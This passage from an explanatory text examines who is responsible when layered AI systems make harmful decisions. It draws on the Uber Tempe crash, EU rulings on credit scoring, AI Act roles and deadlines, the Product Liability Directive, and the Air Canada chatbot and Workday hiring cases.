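| Uber's managers | Operators' working conditions | Had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it |
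| Arizona's transportation department | Companies that test on public roads | Had no process for reviewing safety plans before testing |

Someone looking for one faulty part would have trouble choosing between these, and might overlook the last two rows because the one-second pause and the disabled factory brakes were Uber's design choices, not malfunctions. Asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't identify a single culprit either, since an attentive operator probably would have prevented it and the factory brakes might have too. The benchmarks that require finding one decisive step in an AI agent's failure have the same problem.

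Leveson sorts causes into three levels: the events, the conditions that led to them, and the systemic reasons for those conditions. At Tempe these would include the late braking, the discarded tracking history and the lack of anyone whose main job was safety. She argues that correcting systemic causes does the most good because they contribute to many different accidents. Fixing the tracking software would help with pedestrians whose labels keep changing, but a competent safety manager might also have questioned the pause, the single operator and the disabled brakes.

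Searching for faulty parts is still useful. Leveson presents STAMP as an extension of the older approach, and Uber's engineers had to find and repair the rule that discarded the tracking history. Leveson developed the method she recommends, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons with traditional tools are only beginning. Her account can also make it harder to assign responsibility, because almost any accident will reveal some weakness at every level, and a long list of weaknesses can let each person blame the others.

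It helps to give each constraint an owner. The bank lacked a constraint requiring the assistant to ask for documents before refusing a customer. A manager who owns that constraint needs feedback on it, such as how many customers the assistant refused without asking. A manager who saw only a log of correctly applied rules would misjudge the assistant as badly as the Three Mile Island operators misjudged the reactor from the full tank.

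## Whom the law holds responsible

Lawmakers and courts use three main tests to decide who is responsible for a layered decision: how much an organisation influenced the result, what role it had, and whether it supplied a defective product. Different tests can make different organisations responsible for the same decision.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

The influence test comes from a German dispute about credit scores. The credit agency SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked what information the agency held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

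That last point mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. People subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information.

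In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The EU judges reasoned that a score that "plays a determining role" in granting credit already affects the person significantly. Their ruling covers scores on which a lender "draws strongly".

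The Court of Justice also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, because it would have made no decision. The lender might owe one but generally wouldn't have the information to give it. Applicants would have a right that nobody could fulfil, and firms could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

Automated scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

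A weakness of the test is that a supplier's duties depend on what its customers do. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses every low scorer but only as information at a bank whose staff examine each case. The judges set no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, and the agency may not know how each bank uses its scores.

In the payment-deferral example, the interpreter's record determines the refusal about as firmly as SCHUFA's score did. But the bank runs the whole system, and the company that rents out the model would normally process messages on the bank's behalf. No employee takes part in the refusal, so it is an automated decision and the bank must explain it. The SCHUFA ruling matters more when a separate firm forms its own judgement of the customer and keeps the reasons to itself, as a credit agency does.

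### What the explanation must contain

A later case dealt with the content of the explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although it had told the phone company the opposite.

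In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a system's owner must provide one however complicated the system is. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought that CK, whose score was at issue, should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

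The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank might tell its customer, for example, that a letter from their employer would have led to a different decision. It could rerun its single-model assistant with a letter attached and report any change. Describing the principles that the model actually applied would be harder, and only a faithful explanation would meet the standard.

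Companies can't refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. An applicant may still get separate explanations from the agency and the bank, and the combined explanation may be less accurate.

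The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the AI Act in July 2026 but did not amend the GDPR articles behind these rulings. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 and make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. Britain has replaced its own version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if people are told about them and can comment, reach a human and contest the result. British regulators supervise the bank in this example, so we assume that it also serves customers in Ireland, where EU law applies.

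### Providers, deployers and suppliers

The AI Act assigns duties mainly by role. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

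The bank has both roles. According to a European Commission Q&A, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The bank added such components when it built the assistant around a rented model.

| Organisation | Role | Main duties if the assistant is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, as builder | Provider | Manage risks, check data quality, design for logging and human oversight, register the system |
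| The bank, as user | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs, explain decisions |
| The company that rents out the model | Component supplier, with separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model | Agree in writing what information, access and help the bank will get |
| The guard's vendor | Component supplier | Make the same kind of written agreement |

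*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a finer division into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. These categories describe the bank more precisely, because most of its duties as a provider come from integrating other firms' components.

A deployer can also become a provider of a system that someone else built. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this can happen when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank might buy a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, then start using it to assess loan applicants. The bank would take on the provider's duties for that system.

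The original provider would then have to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the bank access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms could therefore leave the bank with all the duties and no right to this help.

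A bank that builds a high-risk system from a rented model is in a stronger position, because the Act requires the bank, as the system's provider, and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what the bank needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open-source. Since the July 2026 amendments, breaching either duty to help can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

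### A narrow task with a large effect

The deferral assistant might not count as high-risk. It decides whether to postpone a payment, and its rule checks an amount and the number of documents. If the bank added a model that judged whether the customer could resume payments, the assistant would look much more like a system for assessing creditworthiness.

Some systems used in sensitive areas are exempt. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of systems that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* lists narrow procedural tasks among the exemptions. The Act's introductory text gives an example of such a task, turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the bank's interpreter does.

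A firm that sold the interpreter separately might therefore argue that it was exempt, even though the record's missing field for job loss affects every later step. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and Cooley notes that providers who rely on it must still register their systems. But the exemption depends on a system's intended task, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depends on a score's actual effect. A component that organises data can escape the AI Act's main duties and still largely determine a decision.

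Combining tasks can bring a fraud detection system into the creditworthiness category. Systems for detecting financial fraud are excluded from that category, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines limit the exception to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. A bank could therefore probably use the exception for a separate fraud filter, but probably not for a single model that both detects fraud and assesses credit.

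The policy engine may not be an AI system, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a refusal by a simple rule can be an automated decision with a right to an explanation, just like a refusal by a language model.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, which some official guidance still gives. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

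Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. If the bank launched a high-risk assistant in November 2027 and never changed its design, most of the duties might never apply. This exemption is hard to apply to layered systems because their components change at different times. Replacing the interpreting model could change every decision without changing the diagram of the system, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change.

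### A second right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision. If a bank employee read the assistant's recommendation and independently decided to refuse, the decision might not be "solely automated". The GDPR right would then not apply, but Article 86 still could. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.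 On that view, the bank's customer would need to know about the missing letter, not just that an AI system had helped.

Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the consolidated timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules for classifying credit systems as high-risk start in December 2027. In practice the right probably starts then too, because until that date no credit system has the legal status it depends on. The exemption for older systems may delay the right further, since the exemption covers deployers as well as providers.

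The wording also fits the SCHUFA case poorly. If a credit agency runs its own scoring system and sells only the score, the agency is the system's deployer, but the bank refuses the loan. It is debatable whether the bank is "using" the agency's system under its own authority. Unless courts adopt a reading like the one in the SCHUFA case, the applicant could again face one firm that has the reasons and another that made the decision.

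### Defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

The deferral customer would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as a late fee, or discrimination on its own. The customer might have a claim if the refusal led to a diagnosed illness, but would have to show that a defect in the assistant caused the illness.

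To recover the late fee, the customer would have to rely on the contract, national negligence law, or, if the bank had broken data protection rules, the GDPR's right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The directive is more useful when a layered system causes physical harm. Suppose an app tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. An outside supplier's model reads the user's message, and the app maker's rules calculate the dose. The user reports eating 26 grams of carbohydrate, but the model records 62. The rules calculate the correct dose for 62 grams, which is dangerously high for the real meal, and the user ends up in hospital.

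The app maker is liable if the app was defective, meaning not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The model's supplier is also liable if its component was defective and made the app defective. A single misreading would not prove a defect, but a known tendency to swap digits might. If both companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either without working out how much each component contributed, and the companies then have to settle their shares between themselves.

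The result differs if the model worked properly and the fault was in how the components were combined. For example, the user might have mentioned having just been for a long run, which lowers the need for insulin, but the app maker's record had no field for exercise. A component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the product around its component. The app maker remains liable even if it shows that each component met its own specification.

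Claimants would often be unable to prove any of this from outside, so the directive helps them in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
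- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

Companies can rebut these presumptions. An app maker with a complete trace could show that the user typed 62. A company that kept no trace may have nothing to disclose, but it would struggle to rebut a presumption based on complexity.

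### A chatbot in Canada and a hiring tool in California

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal compensated the kind of financial loss that the directive leaves out. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but a page it linked to on the airline's website said that the airline did not refund the difference after travel.

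Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

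The tribunal did not need to know which component had produced the error, or whether a supplier had built it. This helps customers, but the ruling is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it depended on a false statement. The bank's assistant made no false statement about the deferral. It only did not mention that a letter might help, so the customer would have to argue that the omission was misleading.

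In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, a job applicant sued the software supplier for discrimination, rather than the employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

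US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to continue on the theory that the company was an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which only carries out an employer's instructions. She also warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice was similarly concerned that organisations could escape a duty by dividing up the work.

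Because of this distinction, a vendor's legal position depends partly on who supplies the policy judgement. A company that sells a policy engine and leaves employers to write the rules resembles the maker of the spreadsheet, while one that sells a model trained to rank applicants has supplied part of the judgement and is more likely to count as an agent.

In May 2025, Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Her ruling was preliminary, and Workday could later ask her to reverse it. She did not decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. The case so far shows that a vendor can be sued on this theory, but it has not established that Workday is liable.

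### What each test rewards

The table compares the three tests for a loan that a bank refuses because of an outside agency's credit score.

| Test | Who answers | Design it rewards | How an organisation might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, as in SCHUFA | The agency, and the bank too if its refusal is automatic | Several sources of judgement, or a person who can change the result | Reduce each supplier's influence until none is decisive |
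| Role, as in the AI Act | The agency as the scoring system's provider, and possibly the bank as a deployer | A system with one clear provider and documented suppliers | Describe a component's task narrowly, or forbid high-risk uses |
| Defect, as in the Product Liability Directive | Nobody, if the only loss is financial | Separate components with good records, and tests of the whole system | Show that the defect came from another company's design |

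The influence test follows the actual decision most closely, but spreading the scoring across several agencies can weaken it. Suppose a bank uses one agency and refuses everyone with a low score, so the score determines the result. The bank then switches to three agencies and refuses applicants only if at least two scores are low. If each of the other two agencies independently gives a low score 30% of the time, a low score from the first now leads to refusal in 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of cases. Each agency could argue that its score no longer determines the result. The bank would still have to explain its automatic refusal, but would again lack the reasons behind the scores.

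A supplier also has less influence when a person reviews each case. But if the reviewer approves nearly every recommendation, the score is still decisive in practice, and a court could see this from the refusal rates.

Roles are easier to establish in advance. The bank can know before launch that it is the assistant's provider, and a regulator doesn't have to trace a particular refusal to know whom to question. This favours systems with one organisation in charge of the whole. But it can leave that organisation responsible for components it cannot inspect, so its written agreements with suppliers matter a great deal. A large bank may be able to demand test results and notice of model updates, while a small lender that rents the same model may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, even though its legal duties are much the same.

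The defect test gives companies the best reason to keep components separate and record what passes between them, because a supplier with good records can show that the fault arose elsewhere. It also gives the company that assembles the system a reason to test the combination. Both reasons apply only where the system could injure someone or damage property or data. A bank's deferral assistant rarely does any of these, so the directive gives the bank little reason to look for a missing step that costs its customers only money.
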